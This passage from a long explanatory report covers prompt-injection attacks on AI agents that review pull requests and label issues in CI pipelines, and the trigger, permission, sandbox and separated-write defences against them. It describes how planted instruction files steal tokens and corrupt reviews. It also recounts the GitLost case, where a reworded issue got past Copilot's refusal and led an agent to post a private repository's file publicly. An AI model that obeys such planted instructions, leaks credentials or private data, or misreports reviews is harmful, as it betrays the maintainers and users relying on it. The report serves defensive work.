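To test whether the problem is specific to GitHub, the researchers rebuilt two of the Claude attacks for GitLab's CI service and for an agent that reviews pull requests on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Each entry shows how many of five runs succeeded.

| Attack and where it arrived | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a review, through `CLAUDE.md` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
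| Corrupt a review, through the description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steal a token, through `CLAUDE.md` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a token, through the description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Attacks through the instruction file worked every time on all three platforms. An attack through the pull request description also worked every time on Hugging Face, though it had failed everywhere else. The researchers suspect that the agent there doesn't separate a pull request's text from the operator's instructions, but they didn't examine its internals to confirm this.

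The GitLab and Hugging Face results show that moving a workflow to another platform can remove a protection that seemed to come from the model. A maintainer who switches platforms should test the agent again, even if the model stays the same. The researchers wrote those workflows themselves, so the results don't show how GitLab's own AI product, Duo, would behave.

### Why the runner's state matters

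Most research on prompt injection uses simulators, which give the model imitation tools and record what it tries to do with them. Simulators are quick and can't harm anyone, but their tools return invented results. Isbarov and colleagues adapted a set of CI attacks for three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) and compared the simulated outcomes with those on GitHub. They tested 69 "channels", each combining one attack, one model and one task, such as reviewing a pull request. On GitHub, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69.

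| Simulator | Real successes it missed, out of 14 | False alarms, out of 55 | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two worst simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, look best in the last column because their results amount to predicting that every attack fails. That prediction is correct for 55 of the 69 channels, or 79.7%.

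The simulators missed attacks because they didn't reproduce the state of a real runner. On GitHub, the standard checkout step can leave a credential on the machine. In a simulator, a model that obeyed an instruction to fetch the credential found nothing there, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it let attacks succeed that a real sandbox would have stopped, for example by blocking connections to outside servers.

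GitHub's rules about forks also affect the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed one against a workflow that repairs failed builds. When they tried it from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. The workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub's data for fork events lacks a detail that the workflow checks first. A simulator that didn't model this rule would have reported a serious flaw that any outsider could exploit.

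The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulators. Six of the ten attack tasks relied on something that exists only on a live runner, which these simulators were not designed to imitate. Their miss rates would probably be lower on a more typical set of attacks. Still, a clean result from any of the three is weak evidence that a particular pipeline is safe.

### What five clean runs can show

In the table of models, a zero means that an attack failed five times out of five. That leaves a lot of room for luck. Isbarov and colleagues express this with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a small number of trials. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper limit of the interval is

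*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is about 1.96.

For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that works 40% of the time would fail all five runs in about 8% of such tests. By the same method, an attack that worked in all five runs could have a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

It would take 73 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and about 380 to bring it down to 1%. A live run takes one to two minutes, so a project could test one attack on one model 73 times in an afternoon. Even a 5% success rate would give an attacker who opened 14 issues a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, though the maintainers might notice the repeated attempts.

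Most of the attacks that failed all five runs probably have true success rates well below 43.4%. The researchers tested more than 50 combinations of attack, workflow and model on GitHub, and every one either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. If many of the true rates were around 30% or 40%, some combinations should have succeeded once or twice. Five runs still can't establish that any one of these attacks is unlikely to work.

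The interval also covers only repeated attempts at the same attack. A real attacker who fails can write a different one, and repeating the old attack, however many times, doesn't measure how well a model would resist the new one.

### What happens when people keep trying

A public competition gave attackers that freedom. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers came from the security company Gray Swan, and the paper's other contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

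Attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 2.5% in the coding scenarios. Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

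Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and that link could easily have been chance. They concluded that how the company trained the model mattered more. Within a model family, the newer or larger model usually did better. When the organisers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

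Switching to another company's model may not help against a skilled attacker. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

The coding scenarios included simulated reviews of pull requests, with attack text in places such as descriptions and configuration files. None ran in a live CI pipeline, and it is hard to say whether the rates would be higher or lower in one. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which Dziemian and colleagues think is more help than real attackers usually get. This much help is fairly realistic for a public project, because anyone can read the workflow and practise on a copy, as Khan did with Cline's. On the other hand, the competition required the agent to hide the attack, which excluded some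 attacks that would work in a pipeline, such as getting the agent to post a key in a public comment.

### Results for the latest models

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a large improvement in the company's automated tests. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Hidden attacks are much harder to resist than a user's direct attempts to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed to resist only about 0.05% of direct attacks.

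OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it used in those tests, so the model may have been especially well prepared for them. A separate benchmark from Gray Swan is stronger evidence because its attacks came from Gray Swan's competitions. There, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This is a big improvement, but the risk is still too high for a maintainer to trust the agent with a publishing token.

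Anthropic's models have improved too. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan's attacks change over time, so Opus 5 isn't necessarily four times as resistant as Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports.

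OpenAI's section on prompt injection covers coding, tool use and computer use but describes no test in a CI pipeline. Browser tests like Anthropic's can't measure what happens when a harness loads a stranger's file as project guidance.

A model with a perfect score on some of these tests might still follow an attacker's instruction file. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. But in a pipeline, an attacker may not need to override anything, because the harness itself can give the attacker's `AGENTS.md` high priority. A model that ranks its instructions correctly would then be more likely to follow the file.

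How readily a model refuses harmful requests from its own operator may matter more here. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tests weren't about instruction files, but they are a reason not to assume that Opus 5.5 is as resistant as Opus 4.7 was in GitInject.

Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the two models' system card. Maintainers who consult the card should look for tests in which the attack arrives as project guidance. They can also test their own setup with GitInject, which is open source. Adding a workflow to it takes two configuration files and no programming. They should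 use test credentials and repeat the test when they change the model, the agent's version or the trigger.

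## Which limits on triggers, permissions and credentials work?

The date library's maintainers want an agent to review every pull request, including Ana's. Even a recent model may follow an instruction file that a stranger wrote, so the maintainers need limits that still hold when the model fails. They have to decide who may start the agent, whether a maintainer approves each run, what the agent can do and which secrets its job holds. Most of the stronger limits take away part of the service they wanted.

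### Who may start the agent

As Wang and colleagues found, the Anthropic and OpenAI actions have a built-in caller check and Google's doesn't. Maintainers change who can start each one in different places:

| Action | Who can start it by default | How a maintainer changes this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | People with write access | `allowed_non_write_users`, `allowed_bots` |
| Codex Action | People with write access | `allow-users`, `allow-bots` |
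| Gemini CLI Action | Anyone who can trigger the workflow | A condition in the workflow file |

In the first two actions, a maintainer can list a few trusted names, which keeps most of the protection, or enter an asterisk, which allows everyone. Using an asterisk to allow all bots is also risky, because Anthropic's *Security* warns that the action doesn't check an allowed bot's permissions. Anybody's GitHub App could then start the agent on a public repository, which would bring back the flaw Anthropic fixed in January 2026.

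A development copy of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, has a stricter trigger. The workflow in OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review* starts only when somebody comments "/claude" on a pull request and GitHub lists that person as an owner, member or collaborator. A note in the file says these people have write access, but an organisation's members and invited collaborators can have less. With this filter, nothing would happen when Ana opened her pull request, but a maintainer could request a review with one comment.

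A caller limit fails if the check itself is faulty, as Claude Code Action's was, or if an attacker has stolen a trusted account. It also doesn't restrict what the agent reads. Anthropic's `include_comments_by_actor` setting can exclude comments from people who aren't on a list, but the agent still has to read Ana's pull request.

Administrators can also set rules outside the workflow file. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes a feature that lets them choose which people, apps and roles may trigger workflows and which events may start them. GitHub applies these rules before a workflow runs, so a mistake in one file can't override them. A trial setting, "evaluate mode", reports what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. The rules don't limit what a workflow does once it starts, so a project that allows `pull_request_target` for its reviewing agent should check every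 other workflow that uses the same trigger.

### Which files the agent works in

Maintainers who still want reviews of outsiders' work to start automatically need a trigger that supplies the provider's key, which in practice means `pull_request_target`. Public repositories have had to allow this trigger explicitly since December 2, 2026. GitHub closed one gap in the trigger in December 2025 (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). The workflow now always comes from the default branch, so a pull request aimed at an old branch can't start an outdated, faulty version.

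The maintainers then have to show the agent Ana's change without running the agent in a folder of her files. Anthropic recommends copying the base branch into the main folder, so the project's own instruction file stays there. If the agent also needs the proposed files, the workflow can copy them into a subfolder and give the agent access to it. Maintainers should use a harmless test file to confirm that their agent doesn't also load instructions from the subfolder.

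Anthropic's advice to put the pull request's code in a subfolder now conflicts with a GitHub safeguard. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses to copy a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`. The refusal depends on whose code the workflow requests, whatever the destination folder, so it applies to the subfolder too. A workflow that needs the files has to set `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name GitHub chose so that people reviewing the workflow would notice it. An agent that needs only the changed lines can fetch them through GitHub without this exception, but it then can't explore the rest of the proposed code.

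GitHub later added the refusal to older versions of the action. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, workflows that follow a moving label such as `v4` received it automatically, but those that pin an exact version need an update. The refusal doesn't cover workflows that start from a comment, or code that a script downloads without the checkout action.

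As a further protection, Anthropic's action restores the project's configuration from the base branch. The lower-level Claude Code Base Action lacks both this protection and the caller check. However, GitInject's instruction-file attacks worked against the full action with two older Claude models, so maintainers should test the version they run before relying on the restoration.

### Should a maintainer approve each run?

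GitHub lets maintainers hold workflow runs from forks until someone with write access approves them. The strictest option is "Require approval for all external contributors" (Guideflow, *How to require approval for fork pull request workflows*).

This setting doesn't solve the date library's problem. It requires approval for `pull_request` runs from forks, but the agent has no key in those runs even after approval. The agent does have the key in `pull_request_target` runs, which the setting doesn't hold for approval. The maintainers need another way to give consent, such as OpenWrt's comment. They could also store the key in a GitHub "environment", a named group of secrets and rules that can make a job wait for a reviewer.

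Isbarov and colleagues left human approval out of their defence tests because it changes the service from automatic review to review on request. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never runs, which prevents credential theft, corrupted reviews and model charges. If the maintainer agrees, the agent gets the same text, tools and credentials as in an automatic run, so the approval doesn't restrict it any further.

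Approval can therefore stop only the attacks that the maintainer notices. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes, especially those to workflow files. If the run includes an agent, they should check instruction files, agent settings and the pull request's description just as closely.

A careful reader can miss hidden text. Anthropic's action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text, but Anthropic warns that people may find new ways around the filter and recommends reading the raw content. Visible text can also get past a reader. In a pull request that changes forty files, a new one-line instruction for reviewers to ignore one kind of problem may look like an ordinary project rule.

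Approval is still worth having for a small project. An attacker who posts to dozens of repositories within an hour needs a person's approval at each one, and repeated attempts become easy to notice. Checking for planted instructions also takes less time than a full review, so the agent saves the maintainers some work. But Ana may wait days for a volunteer to approve the run, and GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days. Ana could also push another commit after the maintainer has looked, so the agent should review the exact commit that the maintainer read.

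### Token permissions and tools

A reviewing agent needs read access to the repository and, if it posts its own review, write access to pull requests. OpenWrt's workflow grants little more than that. Because the job token can only read the repository's contents, an attacker who injects instructions can't use it to push a commit, but can still get the agent to post a comment that is misleading or contains a secret.

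OpenAI's example review workflow gives the job that runs Codex permission to write on pull requests, even though a separate job posts the review. Maintainers who copy the example should move that permission to the posting job, which needs it.

These permissions limit only the job token, so the workflow should pass that token to Claude Code Action instead of letting it use the Claude app's token. An organisation can also create its own app with just the three permissions the action needs. Anthropic advises against giving a personal access token to an agent that outsiders can start. The token stays the same from run to run, so an attacker might recover it a piece at a time.

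Read access needs limits too. In the attack that Levi described, an issue in a public repository led an agent to reveal the contents of private ones. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that the workflow had standing read access to every repository in the organisation. An ordinary job token is confined to one repository, so an agent with only this token can't leak the others.

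Tool settings limit what the agent can do on the runner. Isbarov and colleagues recorded the settings in the vendors' own example workflows:

| Example workflow | Leaves the job token on the runner after checkout? | What the agent may run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewing pull requests | Yes | Commands for viewing and commenting on pull requests |
| Claude, sorting issues | Yes | No restriction |
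| Codex, reviewing pull requests | Yes | Whatever its default sandbox allows |
| Gemini assistant | No | Five text commands, most of which can read files |
| Cline assistant | Yes | No restriction |

A short list of allowed tools can still be unsafe. The Claude review workflow had one, yet an attack through an instruction file stole its job token. Maintainers should check what each tool can read, including the agent's built-in file reader, and whether the agent can publish what it finds.

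Two settings restrict an agent less than they appear to. Claude has no shell when given a plain written prompt unless the maintainers grant one, but a skill can approve tools for itself, so maintainers have to read the skill too. OpenAI's `read-only` option stops Codex from changing files or using the network but leaves it with elevated privileges on the runner. OpenAI therefore warns against relying on `read-only` alone to protect secrets and recommends keeping the default, `drop-sudo`, which removes those privileges.

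When an agent has to make changes, a maintainer can also limit how often it makes them. Anthropic's action can cap the number of times Claude calls a particular script in one run. If a script that edits labels is capped at two calls, a malicious issue can do only a little damage to the tracker.

The checkout step stores the job token (the table's middle column) so that later Git commands can use it. Setting `persist-credentials: false` turns this off, but a workflow that pushes commits afterwards then has to supply a token for that step. According to *Checkout v7*, the action's manual, version 6 moved the stored credential to a separate file. The Claude workflow that lost its token in GitInject used version 6, so the setting is still needed.

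### How well the limits did in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these limits against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Six use an instruction file, two use the pull request's description and one increases the project's bill. They also set five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability or outdated documentation, to see how each defence affects ordinary reviews. They ran every attack and task five times.

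| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Tasks completed, of 5 | Which attacks still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | All |
| Checkout credential not kept | 6 | 5 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the bill |
| Tool restriction | 5 | 4 | Four corrupted reviews, the bill |
| Markdown files removed | 3 | 4 | Both attacks in the description, the bill |
| All three measures above | 2 | 4 | One corrupted review, the bill |
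| Author filter alone | 0 | 4 | None |
| All three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | None |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 | All |

Not keeping the checkout credential is the only defence that had no drawback, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. But it protects only that credential. Google's example workflow already used this setting, and an attack still obtained the Gemini key.

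Restricting the agent's tools stopped every theft the researchers tried. It didn't stop attacks that made the agent leave problems out of its reviews, because an agent can do that without running a command. The restriction also prevented the agent from doing one task that needed a shell.

Removing Markdown files from the copy stopped all six instruction-file attacks, since the agent had no planted file to load. But the agent then can't properly review documentation, and agents also take guidance from other formats. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test attacks through these formats. They point out that vendors keep adding files of this kind, so a list of files to remove will go out of date.

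Tool restriction and file removal each caused one task to fail, as did all three measures together, so the two probably broke the same task. The researchers recommend combining all three as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' pull requests. A persuasive pull request description can still corrupt a review, so somebody has to read the change before merging it.

#### Why advisory-only permissions scored nine

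An advisory-only agent can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. All nine attacks still worked under this limit because the researchers kept each attack's original definition of success, and none of those definitions required a merge. A theft succeeded when the credential leaked, and an attack on a review succeeded when the review missed the planted problem.

Limiting an agent to advisory-only permissions still matters. In the attack by Choi and colleagues in which an agent merged a change it hadn't read, removing its permission to merge would have left the decision to a person. The limit is useful only if that person reviews the code independently.

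#### Why the author filter scored zero

The author filter blocked all nine attacks because they came from people outside its list of trusted authors. The agent never ran, so this result doesn't show how it would have handled the attacks. A malicious instruction file that maintainers had merged before they added the filter would still work. An attack from a trusted contributor's stolen account might also work, and the November campaign used thousands of compromised accounts.

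The filter also takes away more useful function than the table shows. Only one of the five test tasks failed with the filter on, but it denies all outsiders the automatic review that the date library's maintainers wanted to offer them. A project that only wants reviews of its own team's work would lose almost nothing.

In this test, the filter alone looks better than the filter with the other three measures, which blocks no more attacks and completes one fewer task. The other measures are still worth adding because they limit what the agent can leak if a malicious pull request comes from a trusted account, which the test did not cover. The counts are too small to rank the defences precisely, and they cover only these nine attacks, so they do not measure the share of all attacks that each defence would stop.

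#### Limiting the bill

Only the author filter stopped the attack that runs up the project's bill. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request's description, and a workflow can't lower that limit. The workflow can check the length before calling the model and skip anything too long, but this also excludes some large, legitimate pull requests. Anthropic's `--max-turns` option limits how many steps the agent takes, and GitHub can stop a job after a set time or restrict how many run at once. These settings reduce what each attempt costs the project but don't prevent the attack.

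### Which secrets the job holds

None of those measures removes the provider's key from the job. A reviewing agent needs that key and usually no other stored secret, so maintainers should delete any other secrets its workflow file mentions. In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets belong to a whole repository or organisation, which makes them hard to use safely, especially when workflows share reusable parts. It plans to let maintainers restrict secrets to narrower uses.

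Until then, giving each workflow its own key, as Microsoft recommends, provides some of that benefit. Anthropic advises against using a subscription token as a key shared across an organisation, because the token belongs to the person who created it.

Anthropic's action can also exchange the job's OIDC token for access to Claude, so there is no long-lived key in the repository's settings to steal. But the workflow then needs permission to request OIDC tokens, even if it passes the job token to the action. RyotaK had shown that an injected instruction could misuse this permission to gain write access through the Claude GitHub App.

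The maintainers therefore must choose between two risks. If they use the exchange, they should avoid installing the Claude app unless they need it, and keep the agent's tools away from the job's credentials. If the agent reads strangers' text and has broad tools, a separate stored key with a low spending limit may be safer. A thief could use that key for longer but couldn't change the repository with it.

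### Credentials for publishing

A reviewing agent should never run in a job that can publish the package. Publishing with a short-lived identity also removes the stored token that a thief could use later. Cline adopted this method fully after its token was stolen. It works like the OIDC exchange with a cloud provider, except that the maintainers register their release workflow with the package registry. The reviewing agent's job can't publish with its own signed statement, because that statement names a different workflow.

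An attacker who gets code into the release job can still publish while the job runs, so Cline's precaution about shared caches still matters. The maintainers should also put the publishing step in its own job and give only that job permission to request an OIDC token. The main drawback is that once the maintainers have turned off the older tokens, nobody can publish from their own computer in an emergency.

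After a leak, the maintainers also have to make sure that the old credential no longer works, which Cline at first failed to do. The date library's maintainers could test the old token with a harmless request, such as looking up which registry account it belongs to. The request should fail. GitHub doesn't display a stored secret again, so if they have no other copy, they should run this test from a small workflow without an agent before they delete the secret from GitHub.

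### Matching limits to failures

| Failure | Limit that addresses it |
|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | Write-access check or author filter, backed by GitHub's actor and event rules |
| A pull request replaces the agent's instructions | Base-branch copy, or removal of agents' files from the proposed copy |
| An automatic run reads a planted instruction | Approval by a maintainer who has read the raw text |
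| The agent pushes a bad commit | Job token with read-only access to contents |
| The agent reveals other private repositories | Token confined to one repository |
| The agent finds the token that checkout stored | `persist-credentials: false` |
| The agent uses a command to reach another credential | Short list of tools without a general shell |
| A corrupted review leads to a merge | Advisory-only permissions and a person who reads the change |
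| A long pull request runs up the bill | Length check, turn limit and time limit |
| One leaked key affects several workflows | Separate key for each workflow |
| A thief publishes with a token stolen earlier | Short-lived publishing identity, with older tokens turned off |
| A token that the maintainers meant to revoke still works | Direct test of the old token |

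## What do isolated runners and separate write steps add?

A workflow can follow all the advice on triggers, permissions and credentials and still run its agent in the same job as the provider's key. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an Actions job shares one "trust domain" by default. An outsider who steers the agent can therefore use it to look for credentials, interfere with other tools and contact any server. This default suits ordinary scripts, which do the same thing every time and work faster when they can share files freely.

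Maintainers can isolate the agent so that there is little it can steal or damage. They can also stop it from writing to GitHub, so that a separate job has to apply whatever it suggests.

### What each layer of isolation contains

| Layer | Failure it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh machine for each job | A program planted during one job waits for the next | The agent reads credentials in its own job |
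| Sandbox around the agent | A steered agent reaches the rest of the machine | A tool runs outside the sandbox, or an attacker escapes from it |
| Limits on outgoing connections | The agent sends data to an attacker's server | The agent publishes data through an approved site, such as GitHub |
| No cache or storage shared with release jobs | Files the agent changed end up in a release | The agent gives a bad answer in its own job |

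GitHub's own runners provide isolation automatically. InfoQ (2026) says short-lived environments prevent an attacker from staying on the machine. But they don't protect a key that the agent can read before the job ends.

A sandbox gives little protection unless it covers every tool. Microsoft got Claude Code's key through the file-reading tool because Anthropic had sandboxed only the shell. But many coding agents expect to use the compilers and other programs on the runner, and according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, they break if someone simply puts them in a container. GitHub instead lets the agent see much of the runner's disk, mostly as read-only, and hides selected folders. This works only if GitHub has hidden every folder that holds something sensitive.

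Shared storage can undo the benefit of fresh machines, as Cline's cache probably did. The attack on Codex that Worty and Madder described also used a cache, after escaping a sandbox. A release job should therefore load nothing that an agent's job could have written, even if the agent runs in a sandbox.

### When the project owns the runner

Suppose one of the date library's maintainers offers a spare office computer as a self-hosted runner, and nobody wipes it between jobs. If an injected instruction makes the agent install a program on Monday, that program could still be running on Tuesday, when a release job starts there with permission to publish the package. The computer is also on the employer's network, where some internal services may trust any machine that can reach them, so the agent might get into those services without stealing a credential.

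The maintainers have lost two layers of protection at once, and a sandbox escape would now do more damage. An attacker who escapes on one of GitHub's runners reaches a machine that will soon be deleted, whereas the office computer will run future jobs and is connected to other machines worth attacking.

A safer setup creates a new virtual machine for every job, lets it reach only the addresses the job needs, and uses separate runners for agents and releases. A new container for each job provides weaker isolation because containers share the host's kernel. GitHub offers a preview of "microVMs", small virtual machines with stronger isolation, for agents on compatible hosts.

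### A proposal, a check and a separate write

The separated design has an agent that can only read, ordinary code that checks its answer, and another job that writes. OpenAI's issue labeller already splits the work between two jobs but accepts any label the agent returns. A stricter version for the date library would handle Ana's issue like this:

1. GitHub starts the first job with a read-only job token. The agent reads the issue and returns exactly one label in a fixed format.
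2. GitHub passes the answer to a second job on a different machine. Code there checks that the label is "bug", "enhancement" or "documentation", and stops if it is anything else.
3. The second job, which has permission to change issues, takes the issue's number from GitHub's event record and applies the label.

The check belongs in the second job because a steered agent with a shell could tamper with a check on its own machine. If Ana has reported that the library crashes on February 29, the second job would treat different answers as follows:

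| Agent's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "bug" | The job applies the label |
| "ready-for-release" | The job rejects a label that isn't on the list |
| "bug", followed by a paragraph of text | The job rejects the format |
| "documentation" | The job applies the label, although it is wrong |

The code can check whether a label is permitted but not whether it fits the issue. An injected instruction or an honest mistake by the model could therefore produce a wrong label. A serious bug labeled "documentation" would wait until the summer if nobody looked at documentation issues before then. If the list of permitted labels included "duplicate" and a bot closed duplicates after a week, the bot could close a genuine report that had been mislabeled. The maintainers should permit only labels whose misuse they could tolerate and easily reverse.

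The narrow format also makes data harder to steal. A choice among three labels carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, far too little to hold a key. A comment can hold thousands of characters, and although code can shorten it, remove its links and search it for known secrets, code can't reliably recognise a paragraph copied from a private document. The separated design therefore protects a labeller much better than an agent that writes replies.

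The separate write step adds little overhead. GitHub counts it as one extra job, and the maintainers have to keep the list of labels up to date.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has turned this design into a product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which began at GitHub Next as a project with Microsoft Research and another Microsoft team. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also recommends the product's design in the case study on Claude Code Action.

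According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), the product was released on October 28, 2026, after a technical preview in February and a public preview in June. It is available for every repository on github.com, including those on free plans. GitHub hasn't said how many projects use it. One part of it, the *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (GitHub, 2026), which sets the rules for the agent's proposed writes, was still a working draft in October.

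A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in a Markdown file, with settings at the top for the trigger, the permissions and the kinds of output to allow. GitHub supplies a tool that compiles this into an ordinary workflow file. In its strict mode, the compiler refuses to give the agent's job write permission. A run then goes through these stages:

1. One job checks whether the person who triggered the run has a suitable role. Another cleans the text of the issue or pull request, for example by removing links to untrusted sites and turning HTML comments into visible text.
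2. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall blocks every domain that isn't on the workflow's list.
3. The agent submits the changes it wants to make, and the system stores them until the agent has finished.
4. A separate job examines the stored proposals for threats.
5. If the proposals pass, further jobs apply them. Each has only the permission it needs, so the job that adds labels can change issues but not code.

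GitHub calls the permitted changes "safe outputs". The workflow's author chooses which types to allow, such as comments or pull requests, and can limit their number. An agent limited to three pull requests per run can't open hundreds and overwhelm the maintainers. "Safe" describes how the changes reach GitHub, but their content can still be wrong or harmful.

#### Keeping the provider's key away from the agent

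GitHub keeps the model provider's key in a separate container, a proxy that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the model. The agent never has the key, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal it.

The proxy doesn't stop misuse of the model during the run. GitHub warns against relying on it to tell the agent's requests from those of other code in the agent's container, so an attacker who got code running there could presumably spend the project's money. Default caps limit the loss to $10 per run and $50 per workflow per day. Once a workflow reaches its daily cap, GitHub skips the agent, so a stranger could disable it for a while by using up the budget.

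#### A second model as a threat check

The threat check is also an AI agent. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code, and by default uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks. It has no write permission. By default, nothing reaches the repository if the check finds a threat or hits an error.

The AI check is still the least dependable part of the design. A similar model may share the first one's blind spots, and it reads output that a stranger may have influenced. Its task is narrower, though, because it only looks for problems. Maintainers can add conventional scanners for leaked keys or unsafe code, which don't follow instructions in the text they scan. They can also turn the AI check off, so reviewers of such a workflow should check that setting.

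The separate permissions apply even if the threat check misses an injection, so the job that adds labels still can't push a commit.

#### What the defaults mean for the date library

Two defaults would keep much of Ana's work from the agent. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that workflows with the `pull_request` trigger don't run on pull requests from forks unless the workflow's author allows them. On public repositories, when the agent fetches material through GitHub's tools, the integrity filter removes anything by someone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. A maintainer can admit an item by adding an approval label.

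These defaults are sensible, but they keep the date library's agent from saving maintainers work. A maintainer who has to approve every issue before the agent can read it could choose the label at the same time. The project can lower the filter for its labeller because that agent can only choose from a short list. An agent that comments on issues or proposes code needs more protection.

Maintainers can also weaken the design by accident. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a workflow author grants directly. Adding a job that runs a script from the agent's output would reintroduce the prompt-to-script fault. In GitHub's diagram of a run, the agent's job also saves its cache before the threat check starts, so a release job shouldn't use that cache.

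The `staged` setting shows what the agent would have changed without making the changes. The maintainers could run the labeller this way on real issues for a few weeks before letting it apply labels. GitHub also records the agent's network requests and tool calls, which would help them investigate a suspicious run.

### GitLost

The best-known outside test of GitHub's design came from Noma Security in July 2026. Levi, the company's research lead, named the result GitLost. Noma set up an organisation with a public repository and a private one, and gave an agentic workflow these properties:

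- It started when somebody, or an automated rule, assigned an issue in the public repository.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.
- The agent could reply with a public comment.

Noma then opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but contained an instruction to the agent. An automated rule assigned the issue and the workflow started. The agent fetched a file from the private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. An outsider could have done the same without write access, credentials or code.

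GitHub had guardrails against this kind of request. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the instruction on its own but followed it after Noma changed the wording. Levi had tried several variations, as a real attacker would, so the refusal was useful only against people who gave up early.

None of the main isolation layers had to fail for the attack to work. The agent read a file the workflow's credential allowed it to read and published it through an output the workflow's author had allowed. It didn't need to escape from its container, contact an unapproved server or change any code. GitHub's automatic removal of secrets wouldn't have helped, because it searches for the exact values of stored credentials, and an ordinary private document contains none.

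#### Who was responsible?

Expert Insights blames the combination of an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that Noma could bypass through the wording of its prompt. That seems fair. Somebody must have given the workflow a broader credential than the job token, even though GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions. But the product also allowed a single workflow to hold that credential and read public comments, and a maintainer who had read about its many safeguards could easily have thought the combination was safe.

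Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's report on Levi's work, GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but hadn't added the note, and it didn't answer questions from The Register. GitHub's side of the dispute is mostly unknown.

Noma demonstrated GitLost on its own repositories, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no reported exploitation and no CVE as of September 7. This is only mildly reassuring, because an organisation that wasn't looking for such a comment might never notice it.

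#### Limiting what the agent can read

A credential confined to the public repository would have prevented the GitLost leak, so The Next Web was too pessimistic when it described GitLost as having no code fix. The description is right about the model, which may always be vulnerable to a new wording.

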